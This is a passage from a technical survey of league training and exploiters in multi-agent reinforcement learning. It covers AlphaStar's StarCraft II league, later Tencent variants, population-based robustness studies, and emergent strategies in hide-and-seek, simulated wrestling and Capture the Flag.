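Each of the 12 learners trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. Each learner ran 16,000 games at once and processed about 50,000 steps a second. By the end, the league had almost 900 frozen players.

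That number suggests that few exploiters reached the 70% mark and that most entered the league because they had used up their steps. The main agents' fortieth copy appeared on day 20, so they saved one about every 12 hours, or about 88 each over the whole run. If the exploiters had trained at the same speed and always used up their steps, the league would have ended with about 920 players. Any early success would have pushed the total higher. Exploiters that missed the mark could still be useful. For example, a main exploiter that always beat the Zerg main agent but lost to the other two would fall short of 70% but still expose a serious weakness.

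DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online platform, which matches players of similar rating. To make the contest fair, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and to a camera view like a human player's. The opponents had agreed to possible matches against AlphaStar but did not know when they were playing it.

| Version | Training in the league | Position among ranked human players |
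|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | Above 84% |
| Mid | 27 days | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | Above 99.8% |

The ranking covers about 90,000 players on the European server. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. These results are excellent but not superhuman. According to the BBC, DeepMind acknowledged that 50 to 100 people on Battle.net were still better.

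### What the exploiters added

The Battle.net results don't show how much the exploiters contributed, because DeepMind did not send a version trained without them. The evidence comes from smaller leagues in the simplified set-up, with a limit of 10 billion training steps. Vinyals and colleagues added the two kinds of exploiter in turn:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
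|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points in total. This gain is smaller than the same number of points on the usual Elo scale, because a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of games under the formula printed in the paper, compared with about 91% under the usual one. By the paper's formula, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning 67% of games, or 76% by the approximation printed next to it. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, since every exploiter is an additional learner with its own games.

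The choice of test opponents may also have helped the larger leagues. Besides the agents with hand-picked strategies, the test set contained the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from a full league, so a main agent that had trained against league exploiters faced a familiar kind of opponent.

The relative population performance rose much more sharply, but it is a different measure. It comes from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* and is expressed here as a win rate between two leagues that each play their equilibrium mixture, so 50% means that they are equally strong. The scores of 6%, 35% and 62% must come from a comparison with some other league, which the figure doesn't identify. None of the three leagues in the table can be the common opponent, because any league scores 50% against itself. The scores also can't be averages of the three leagues' results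 against each other, because their mean would then be 50%, and it is 34%.

Vinyals and colleagues say that this measure captures exploitability, but it does so for the league as a whole. A small example with two leagues, A and B, of two players each shows why that matters:

| Win rate of A's players | Against B1 | Against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 30% |
| A2 | 20% | 80% |

If league A uses its two players, A1 and A2, half the time each, it wins 55% of its games whichever player league B chooses. Its relative population performance is therefore 55%, which makes it look slightly stronger than B. But if A has to use the same player every time and B knows which one, B can hold A1 to a 30% win rate or A2 to 20%. DeepMind deployed one agent per race, so the relevant figure is that agent's worst result, which relative population performance doesn't measure.

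The measure also counts the exploiters as league members. A larger league can cover its weaknesses by switching between players, so some of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from the exploiters' own strategies rather than better main agents. The Elo column is better evidence that exploiters helped the main agents, but it measures average strength. Neither column shows how a main agent performs against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

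### Signs of robustness within the league

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents from the full run against 17 strategies that the league had not trained on directly. To create these validation agents, they trained separate agents without exploiters and fixed z to a chosen strategy, such as an early air force or a "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive buildings placed near the enemy's base. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of them. (The figure's caption has this the wrong way round and reports a growing share of validation agents beating the main agents, but the axis label and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

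This is useful evidence that the main agents did not just memorise answers to their own league's strategies. However, a validation agent counted as beaten if it won no more than 80 of 160 games, so a strategy that still won 45% of the time would count as beaten. The validation agents were also based on human openings and did not train against the final AlphaStar, whereas a new attacker could keep changing its strategy until it found one that worked.

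The researchers then searched the full league's results for cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while about 200 contained only main agents.

Some of the contrast in the raw numbers arises because most players in the league were exploiters. If about 260 of the 900 players were main agents, as their schedule implies, there were around 3 million possible trios of main agents and 118 million trios with at least one exploiter. Cycles then made up roughly 1 in 15,000 of the main-agent trios and 1 in 40 of the others, so they were still several hundred times rarer among main agents.

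The main agents mostly made steady progress, with newer versions beating older ones. The equilibrium mixture of the whole league supports this, since most of its weight was on recent players. The fortieth copy, for example, stayed in the mixture for only five days before newer agents replaced it. This is good evidence that league training avoided the cycles that can occur in plain self-play. But the evidence covers only strategies the league had found, so a main agent could beat all its predecessors and still share a weakness with them.

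The main exploiters' ratings fell during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as another sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the ratings may also have fallen because the exploiters kept restarting from the same human-trained networks, with the same number of steps, while the rest of the league improved. The exploiters would then have fallen behind even if the main agents' weaknesses had remained, as happened in *TStarBot-X*. The ratings also came from games against the whole league, and a good specialist can lose most of those games while still beating its target.

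### What human opponents found

The design of the Battle.net games made them a poor test of exploitability. Vinyals and colleagues kept AlphaStar anonymous to measure its strength under stable conditions, and they state that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Someone who plays a single game without knowing who the opponent is has little chance to find a weakness and use it again.

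Players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays then showed actions that would be extremely hard for a person. DeepMind stopped the middle round of tests early because of this, and regularly switched accounts in the final round.

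Even under these conditions, opponents found weaknesses. Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top three players, told the BBC about a game in which someone built an army of only air units. AlphaStar "didn't really know how to respond", failed to adapt and lost. Sekha found this interesting because good players tend to stick to standard styles, while weaker ones often play strangely. An agent trained on good players' games would have seen fewer such armies. One game can't establish a blind spot, but the exploiters were meant to find this kind of failure. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, likewise told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

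An earlier version of AlphaStar provides a clearer case. In December 2018, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost five games in a row to AlphaStar. He then won a live game in January 2019 by exploiting what AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. The agent he beat was a prototype with a new camera restriction, so he may have won because it was weaker, not because he had learned from the earlier games. The league that produced the Grandmaster results also came later, but when DeepMind announced those results, Komincz said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

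The agents in *VGC-Bench* (2025) play competitive Pokémon. The best one beat an intermediate player in all five of their games and won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. After enough games in a row, though, strong human players adapted and began to beat it.

### Whether anyone attacked the finished agents

No one appears to have published an attack trained against the final AlphaStar agents. One reason may be that outsiders could not easily train one. An attacker needs to play the frozen agent a very large number of times, and DeepMind's paper lists replays, pseudocode and a description of the architecture as available, but not the trained networks. KataGo is open source, so Wang and colleagues could train against it for as long as they needed. Other StarCraft II agents have lost to trained attackers. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*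 (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) credits Guo and colleagues with such an attack in 2021, but does not name AlphaStar as the target.

DeepMind's later work on the game did not fill this gap. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trains agents from recorded games, measures robustness by an agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents. This measure is stricter than an average, but it can only reveal weaknesses that those reference agents happen to exploit.

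The closest evidence comes from other games, and it is discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter, in which new exploiters trained against frozen agents until they stopped improving. They beat league-trained agents about 94% of the time on either side of the screen. Against agents whose two sides had learned independently, the figures were 96% and 91%, so the league gave no clear protection. AlphaStar had human data and an unusually large league, and may well have been harder to beat. But we can't tell from its Grandmaster rating, since KataGo was also stronger than nearly all its human opponents when a trained attacker beat it.

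## Running leagues on smaller budgets and in other games

AlphaStar's league trained 12 learners for 44 days, which takes more compute than most other groups have. Smaller leagues have had two main problems. Their agents settle on a few similar strategies, and their exploiters find too few weaknesses or take too long to find them. Most of the remedies give the exploiters more direction, because a small league has too little compute to rely on them finding weaknesses by chance.

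### When the whole league plays the same way

Tencent's league, described in *TStarBot-X*, played only Zerg against Zerg on one StarCraft II map. It ran on 144 graphics processors and generated games at about 1/73 the rate of AlphaStar's league. The team first copied AlphaStar's configuration, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several repeated runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. The rest of the league also used few types of units.

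The exploiters were part of the problem because training them for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days between resets, and with fewer steps they were too weak to challenge the main agent. To give them better starting points, the team fine-tuned the human-trained network on six subsets of human games, each featuring one unit or strategy, such as flying mutalisks or an early attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from one of these networks already has a style of play and only needs to learn how to use it against the main agent.

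The team also introduced a new type of exploiter. When it resets, it continues from an earlier exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the current main agent, because a strategy that sometimes works is worth improving. If no earlier exploiter qualifies, it restarts from its original network. The team tried continuing from the exploiter with the highest win rate instead, but this could fill the league with strong copies of one strategy and disrupt the main agent's training.

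Two other changes helped the main agent directly. Hand-written rules pushed it towards a few sensible responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. In the last 15 days of the 57-day run, a penalty kept its opening play close to its previous checkpoint's.

In week-long comparisons on the same hardware, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the copied league. They raised the relative population performance of the whole league only slightly, but clearly raised that of its main agents. Adding the checkpoint penalty then raised both by a large margin, which means that much of the final improvement had little to do with exploiters.

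The finished agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters. No expert played more than 13 games, which left little time to look for a weakness. The only player to win a game said the agent was bad at handling several things at once.

Large leagues can have the same problem. The Tencent team examined AlphaStar's games against humans and found that the Zerg agent had used the same four unit types in all its games against other Zerg players.

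### Giving exploiters explicit goals

ROA-Star, a 2023 Tencent project, deals with exploiters that stop finding weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues re-ran AlphaStar's method for ten days with Protoss on one map, and the exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that searching the whole range of strategies had become too hard, so they assigned most exploiters a strategy to follow.

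The assignments use AlphaStar's strategy statistic, z, which summarises how a human player developed an army in one game. The researchers selected 193 of these. For each one, the training program records how often the main agent wins when told to follow it, and how far the main agent's build order departs from it. Whenever an exploiter resets, it takes on one of these roles:

| Role | Share of resets | Strategy to follow | Starting network |
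|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often | Current main agent |
| Explorative | 50% | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately | Human-trained network |
| Unconditioned | 20% | None | As in AlphaStar |

The exploiter keeps its strategy until the next reset. An exploitative exploiter can spend that time refining its unit control in a strategy that already works. An explorative exploiter tries strategies the main agent has barely learned to play.

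AlphaStar rewarded agents for following z, but an agent could collect much of this reward by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. Explorative exploiters therefore earn the reward only up to their first mistake in the build order, and an extra training term pushes them towards the item they missed. In a test on six uncommon build orders, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never completed the last item. With the new method, they built it 50% to 80% of the time once everything before it was correct.

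ROA-Star's agents also learn to infer what the opponent is doing out of sight. Huang and colleagues had noticed in DeepMind's published replays that AlphaStar scouted poorly and lost easily to cannon rushes. They trained a network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research from what is visible, and gave the agents its internal summary as an extra input. Every 30 seconds, an agent also receives a scouting reward:

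$$r_{\text{scout}} = \max\big(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\, 0\big)$$

H is the network's prediction error, and t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when that error is lowest. An agent that sends a unit to scout the enemy's base reduces the error and receives the reduction as a reward. The agent is not penalised when the error rises, because prediction gets harder as the game goes on. In a five-day test, these additions raised the main agent's win rate against an opponent specialising in one type of ground attack from 22% to 52%. Its win rate against three other specialists rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

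For the overall comparison, the main agents from ROA-Star and the AlphaStar re-run each played every member of both leagues after ten days of training:

| | AlphaStar re-run | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

ROA-Star seems moderately better than the re-run on average, but the gap is much larger in the worst case, where at least one opponent beat the re-run's main agent almost every time. This test favours ROA-Star somewhat, because its main agent had trained against the more varied of the two leagues. The re-run was also much smaller than DeepMind's league, so we can't infer from its 1% how the Grandmaster version of AlphaStar would have done.

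After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three leading professionals, in two sessions a week apart. The professionals could study replays during the breaks. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could continually beat the agent. But its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It had won the opening best-of-five against each of them, so against Jieshi and MacSed it can have won at most 7 of the remaining 15 to 17 games. An agent with an easily repeated weakness would have done much worse, but 20 games are few compared with the millions a trained attacker can play.

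According to the ROA-Star paper, its main agent trained for 44 billion steps, while each of AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 190 billion, a little over four times as many. Counting all the learners (4 in ROA-Star and 12 in AlphaStar), the difference is about 13 times. The paper describes these savings as "orders of magnitude".

### Making exploiters learn faster

An exploiter normally learns only from the final result, which says little about which of its many actions mattered. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, get a more frequent signal from the target. The main agent under attack is frozen, and it already contains a network that estimates how well it is doing. After each action, the exploiter's reward is higher if that estimate is lower:

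$$R_{\text{minimax}} = R - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q_{\text{target}}(s', a)$$

Here R is the ordinary reward, and Q_target(s′, a) is the target's estimate of its own prospects if it takes action a in the new situation s′. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α sets how much the estimate counts. The extra term is zero when the game ends. The researchers also shift it so that it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter might get more reward by prolonging a good position than by winning.

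They kept α between 0.005 and 0.1 because the target's estimates can be wrong. In Connect 4, they used a target that looks only three moves ahead. An exploiter that learned only from the target's estimates scored about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. With α at 0.01, an exploiter that also learned from game results improved faster than an ordinary exploiter.

This signal is least useful when the target's estimate misses the weakness. KataGo's estimate usually showed it winning until just before the attacker captured its ring, so rewarding an exploiter for lowering that estimate would have given it almost no incentive to surround the ring. A small α limits the damage, but the method probably speeds up the search mainly for weaknesses that the target's estimate partly reflects.

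The largest test used For Honor, a sword-fighting game from Ubisoft. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter, used two GPUs and ran the game on a single machine. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters, while the ordinary method produced 13.

In 24-hour runs, the researchers also tried rewarding exploiters for landing hits or penalising them for being hit. The main agent from the Minimax league beat those from the other leagues in 66% to 80% of duels, winning most often against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters and least often against the one whose exploiters were rewarded for hits. These figures come from the best of three runs for each method. They show that exploiters that learned faster produced a stronger main agent, but they don't measure how exploitable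 it was, because the main agents played only each other. In the Atari game Boxing, a simpler reward for each hit trained an exploiter faster than the Minimax reward did.

### How many opponents are enough

None of these three projects reports training a new attacker against its finished agent. Czempin and Gleave did this in two small games. They trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between improving all the opponents against the frozen agent and improving the agent against all the frozen opponents. After the agent had trained for 25 million steps, they froze it and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. In most experiments, they trained five agents this way and attacked each with three adversaries.

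One game was a zero-sum version of laser tag. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning against victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many against victims trained with 80 opponents. Robustness generally increased as the number of training opponents rose from 20 to 80, but with diminishing returns.

For this protection, every opponent must train for as long as the main learner, so a population of 80 requires 81 times as much training as self-play, or about 2 billion steps in total. An adversary trained for under 30 million steps could still beat the resulting agent. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training may be worthwhile if the defender can limit how many games an attacker plays against the agent.

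With longer training, however, adversaries eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while their average score against self-play victims fell after 20 million steps. Self-play was more robust by that measure, but Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training is just less stable against self-play victims, some of which were naturally hard to beat while others were easy.

In the other game, Simple Push, two agents compete for position around a target that only one of them can identify. Training against 2 opponents gave about as much protection as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and Simple Push has only a handful. StarCraft II has far more strategies, and in laser tag even 80 opponents weren't enough.

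### Ratings in a fighting-game league

The Street Fighter agents that faced new attackers in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Zihan Ding, came from several training methods, one of them a league with exploiters. In that league, each side of the screen had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. All the population-based methods started from an agent trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The thesis reports how long each method trained and the rating of its best agent:

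| Method | Training steps (left / right side) | Best Elo (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 million / 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 |
| FSP | 262 million / 244 million | 1,079 / 1,150 |
| PSRO | 176 million / 161 million | 1,262 / 1,517 |
| League | 647 million / 630 million | 1,682 / 1,503 |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1,395 / 1,541 |

The league trained for about 14 times as many steps as independent learning and produced much higher ratings. Its agents still weren't especially strong, since the built-in opponent had a higher rating than the league's best right-side agent.

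The league's exploiters found weaknesses. At one stage, a main exploiter beat every earlier version of its target with high probability. The target's current version beat the exploiter, so the target had apparently learned to counter it. But neither this result nor a high rating shows how an agent would do against an attacker from outside the league.

### Mixing in opponents from outside the league

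League members tend to resemble each other because they learn from the same games and often start from the same networks. Training can counter this by including fixed opponents from outside the league. The clearest test comes from Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens training, in which one version reserved at least 40% of opponent selections for fixed opponents and another differed only in that setting. The fixed opponents were a random player, a rule-based program and agents trained with five different algorithms.

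| | No reserved share | At least 40% reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' average score against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Average place among 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

Of the outsiders, only the two language models were new, because the rule-based program and the random player were already in the training pool. Both models were poor players, and one won just half its games against the random player. The result therefore shows better play against weak, unfamiliar opponents, but not resistance to an opponent that trains to exploit the agent. Each version had only one random seed, so part of the difference may be chance.

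*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mixture to train racing drones. With probability 75%, the learner's opponents came from its own past checkpoints, favoring recent ones. Otherwise, they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 were snapshots from a run in which four agents learned together. The setup had no exploiters, and training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

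In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained policy completed more of the course than any other method's policy and averaged 4.96 seconds a lap. FSP completed about 80% of the course and averaged 5.06 seconds. The league-trained drones were helped by test opponents that included the same kinds of policies as the fixed pool. But they also did better than the FSP drones when each type raced copies of itself in larger groups than either had trained with, and completed 56% of the course on average with eight drones on the track.

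In real races with three of these drones and a Swiss champion pilot, the drones completed 92% of the course on average and the pilot 58%. Racing is not a zero-sum game, since everyone loses in a crash, and none of these opponents was trained to make the drones fail. The study therefore supports training against varied opponents to prepare for unfamiliar traffic, but it does not measure exploitability.

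### Signs to watch during a run

Exploiter win rates can fall because the main agent has become harder to exploit or because the exploiters are too weak to find its remaining weaknesses. The falling exploiter ratings in AlphaStar's league are ambiguous in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' re-run of AlphaStar, the exploiters lost their advantage even though another opponent could still beat the main agent in 99% of games. One way to check is to train one exploiter for much longer, or to give it a different starting network or goal. If it succeeds, the falling win rates were a sign of weak exploiters.

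Diversity should be measured separately, because ratings can rise while the league's strategies become less varied, as happened in Tencent's first attempt. The simplest method is to count which units or openings each agent uses. Huang and colleagues also calculated how similar every pair of exploiters was and took the determinant of the resulting table. For two agents with similarity s, this is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical agents and approaches 1 as they become more different. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and those of the AlphaStar re-run scored 0.002. This score doesn't measure how good the strategies are, so it should be read alongside the exploiters' win rates.

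An agent's worst win rate against past players shows forgetting that its average hides. At the end of the run in *TStarBot-X*, the main agent won more than half its games against nearly every earlier player, but a few recent exploiters still beat it. However, the lowest of many measured win rates is partly bad luck. If an agent is exactly even with 500 opponents and plays each 100 times, its worst result will typically be about 35%. The worst match-ups therefore need a second set of games before they count as weaknesses.

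Finally, some opponents should stay out of training. They should include strong players with different training methods or starting networks, since beating weak ones is little evidence of strength. Results against these opponents should not be used to choose which checkpoint to keep, because the test would then no longer be independent. In Ananda Kumar's experiments, an agent's rank among the trained agents had almost no correlation with its rank against the language models (−0.12).

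## Letting competition generate the tasks: hide-and-seek

In AlphaStar's league, the designers decided which agents would act as exploiters and when to reset each one. In some other training set-ups, two sides train against each other without such roles, and whatever one side learns becomes the other side's next problem. This is the purest form of autocurriculum. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a game of hide-and-seek.

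### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. The play area contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, drag objects, or lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

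After this preparation phase, each hider receives +1 for every step in which no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose points for straying far outside the play area. The reward does not directly depend on boxes or ramps, so the agents have a reason to use them only if doing so affects who can see whom.

All the agents share one neural network, which learns by self-play, but each agent acts only on its own observations. Training a separate network for each agent led to the same stages but took more games.

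### Six stages of strategy

Behaviour changed in the following order:

1. Running and chasing. The reward favours hiders that stay out of sight and seekers that keep them in view, so both sides learn crude versions of this first.
2. Shelters. Running away works less well as the seekers get better at chasing. After about 25 million games, the hiders learn to push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide behind them.
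3. Ramps. A closed shelter leaves the seekers with nothing to see. After another 75 million games, they learn to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in.
4. Locking the ramps away. About 10 million games later, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build. They have to do both jobs during the preparation phase, so they divide the work and pass boxes to each other.
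5. Riding on boxes. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learn to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. Locking everything. The hiders respond by locking all the boxes before they build their shelter.

The hiders needed about 10 million games to learn to counter ramps, while the seekers needed about 270 million to learn to counter locked ramps by riding boxes. This is likely because the hiders could improve gradually, since dragging one ramp a little further away makes some games easier to win. Box riding requires several steps in the right order, and a seeker that completes only some of them has wasted time it could have spent looking for hiders.

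Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. They now think the game as it stands probably has no more than six stages, because its objects and rules allow only a limited range of strategies. That is plausible, but so was their earlier prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

### What the sequence depends on

The later stages appeared only under suitable training conditions, including a large enough batch size, which is the amount of experience the program collects before each update to the network. With batches of 32,000 fragments of play or more, the agents needed about the same number of games to reach the fourth stage, but they got there in much less time with larger batches. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, they never reached the fourth stage in the games allotted to them, as OpenAI notes in its summary of the project.

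When the researchers randomised less of the environment, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled on simpler strategies, such as running away with a box as a shield. A fixed layout probably lets agents succeed with habits that suit that layout, so they have less need for a general method of building shelters.

A third condition is that the value function, the network that predicts future reward during training, receives information the agents cannot see. It did in the main runs, as in AlphaStar's. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what each agent could see, training got stuck at the third stage. Smaller rule changes mattered too. For example, giving each agent its own lock instead of one per team greatly increased the number of games needed.

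The agents played essentially the same game for the same reward in all these experiments, so a missing stage doesn't mean the game has no better strategy. A larger batch or more varied layouts may be enough for the agents to find one.

### Comparison with curiosity

Rewarding curiosity is another way to make agents explore without giving them a task. Baker and colleagues used count-based exploration, in which an agent tracks how often it has visited each situation and earns more reward for rare ones. What it learns depends on what counts as a situation. When only box positions counted, agents moved boxes to new places. They interacted with the objects much less when everything they could observe counted, because there were many easier ways to reach a new situation.

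The hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the curious agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose. This supports the claim that competition directs exploration towards useful skills. But the comparison depends partly on judgement, and it favours hide-and-seek, because agents in a game about hiding will naturally build things that people recognise as shelters.

To compare agents more objectively, the researchers fine-tuned the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and measured them against agents trained by curiosity and agents that started from scratch.

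| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
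| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes to marked positions | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround an object with boxes | Same final score as the curious agents, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hide-and-seek agents had already spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. OpenAI suggests that their skills are "entangled", meaning that the network cannot easily separate moving a box precisely from the rest of its hide-and-seek strategy. The agents may therefore be unable to use what they learned in the game's six stages elsewhere.

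### Competition finds whatever the simulator allows

Box riding works because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it therefore pushes the box along as it moves. Nobody intended this, and it would not work with a real box.

OpenAI's summary gives other examples. Some hiders exploited how the simulator handles contact between objects to push the ramps out of the play area. Some seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Before the designers added the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

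Each of these strategies earns reward under the rules as the simulator implements them, so training reinforces them. This is useful to a designer because competing agents will test a simulator more thoroughly than a person would. But somebody has to watch the games. A rising score may come from a flaw in the simulator, and the other side may then learn a defence that is useless anywhere else, as partly happened in the sixth stage.

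Whether an exploit like box riding matters depends on where the agent will be used. It is wasted effort for a robot trained in simulation, but a program that will only play inside the simulator can legitimately use it, and an agent that cannot counter it there has a real weakness.

### Simulated wrestlers

Two years earlier, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had trained simulated two-legged and four-legged agents in simple contests: wrestling in a ring, racing past each other, blocking a runner and taking penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. The agents learned to duck, tackle, block with their arms and feint, although they received no reward specifically for these moves.

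They could not have learned this from wins and losses alone, because an agent that cannot stand up almost never wins by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a second reward for basic skills such as standing and walking, and gradually removed it:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

Here s_t is the reward for basic skills at step t, and R is the reward for the result of the contest, which counts only at the final step T. The weight α_t falls from 1 to 0 during roughly the first 10% to 15% of training. Agents that kept the basic-skills reward throughout training did worse. Their wrestlers mostly learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and their goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to stop the ball.

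The researchers also varied how far back in training the opponents came from, then had the resulting wrestlers fight each other. The table shows how often each won against the other three:

| Opponents during training | Two-legged body | Four-legged body |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

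Training against only the latest version produced the lowest win rate for both bodies, although the first three rows differ only slightly for the four-legged one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that very old opponents are useless for training the two-legged agent because an untrained one falls over within a few steps. An untrained four-legged agent still gets in the way in a small ring.

After long training, the agents also became too specialised in beating the opponents they trained with, and did badly against agents from a run with a different random seed. Training three policies together, each against all the others and their past versions, made the two-legged wrestlers clearly stronger than agents trained alone. It made little difference for the four-legged wrestlers, perhaps because their separate runs produced similar strategies.

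In a separate test, an agent trained to wrestle had to stay standing in simulated wind, which it had never experienced. It lasted an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The skill transferred, but to a closely related task, since wrestling also involves resisting pushes.

### Capture the Flag and evolving rewards

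The designers of hide-and-seek chose a reward that agents receive at every step. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let a population of agents develop its own reward. They trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and bring it home. Agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and each game used a newly generated map.

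Training had two levels. At the inner level, each agent used reinforcement learning to learn from its own internal reward, which assigned a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. At the outer level, the program periodically compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. A weaker agent copied the better one's network, internal reward and learning settings, then raised or lowered some of the copied values by 20%. Internal rewards that led to wins therefore spread through the population.

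These rewards changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high at first and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. The population's agents beat strong human players. An agent that learned only from wins and losses made no progress, and one rewarded with the game's standard points stopped improving before it reached those players' level.

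Jaderberg and colleagues then tested whether people could exploit the finished agents. Two professional game testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' usual routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed in every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew about 6%.

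The agents were the same in both tests, so they still had their habits in the second, but two people could not exploit those habits in the time available when the map kept changing. A new map each game protects against an opponent that memorises routes, but not necessarily against one that finds a weakness common to all maps.

### Choosing opponents and environments together

Hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag both used random layouts. MAESTRO deliberately chooses both the layout and the opponent, because an opponent may be dangerous in one layout and harmless in another. For example, a player that charges straight ahead is a problem in an open field but not in a maze.

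Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, select pairs by regret, which is how much better the best possible policy would have done in the same situation:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi') = V^{\theta}(\pi^*, \pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi')$$

V is the average score in environment θ against opponent π′, π is the learner, and π* is the best policy for that environment and opponent. Regret is more useful here than the learner's losses because it is zero when nobody can win. If the generator walls the players off from each other, for example, the program does not waste games on that layout.

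They illustrate the need for joint selection with a table of regrets:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

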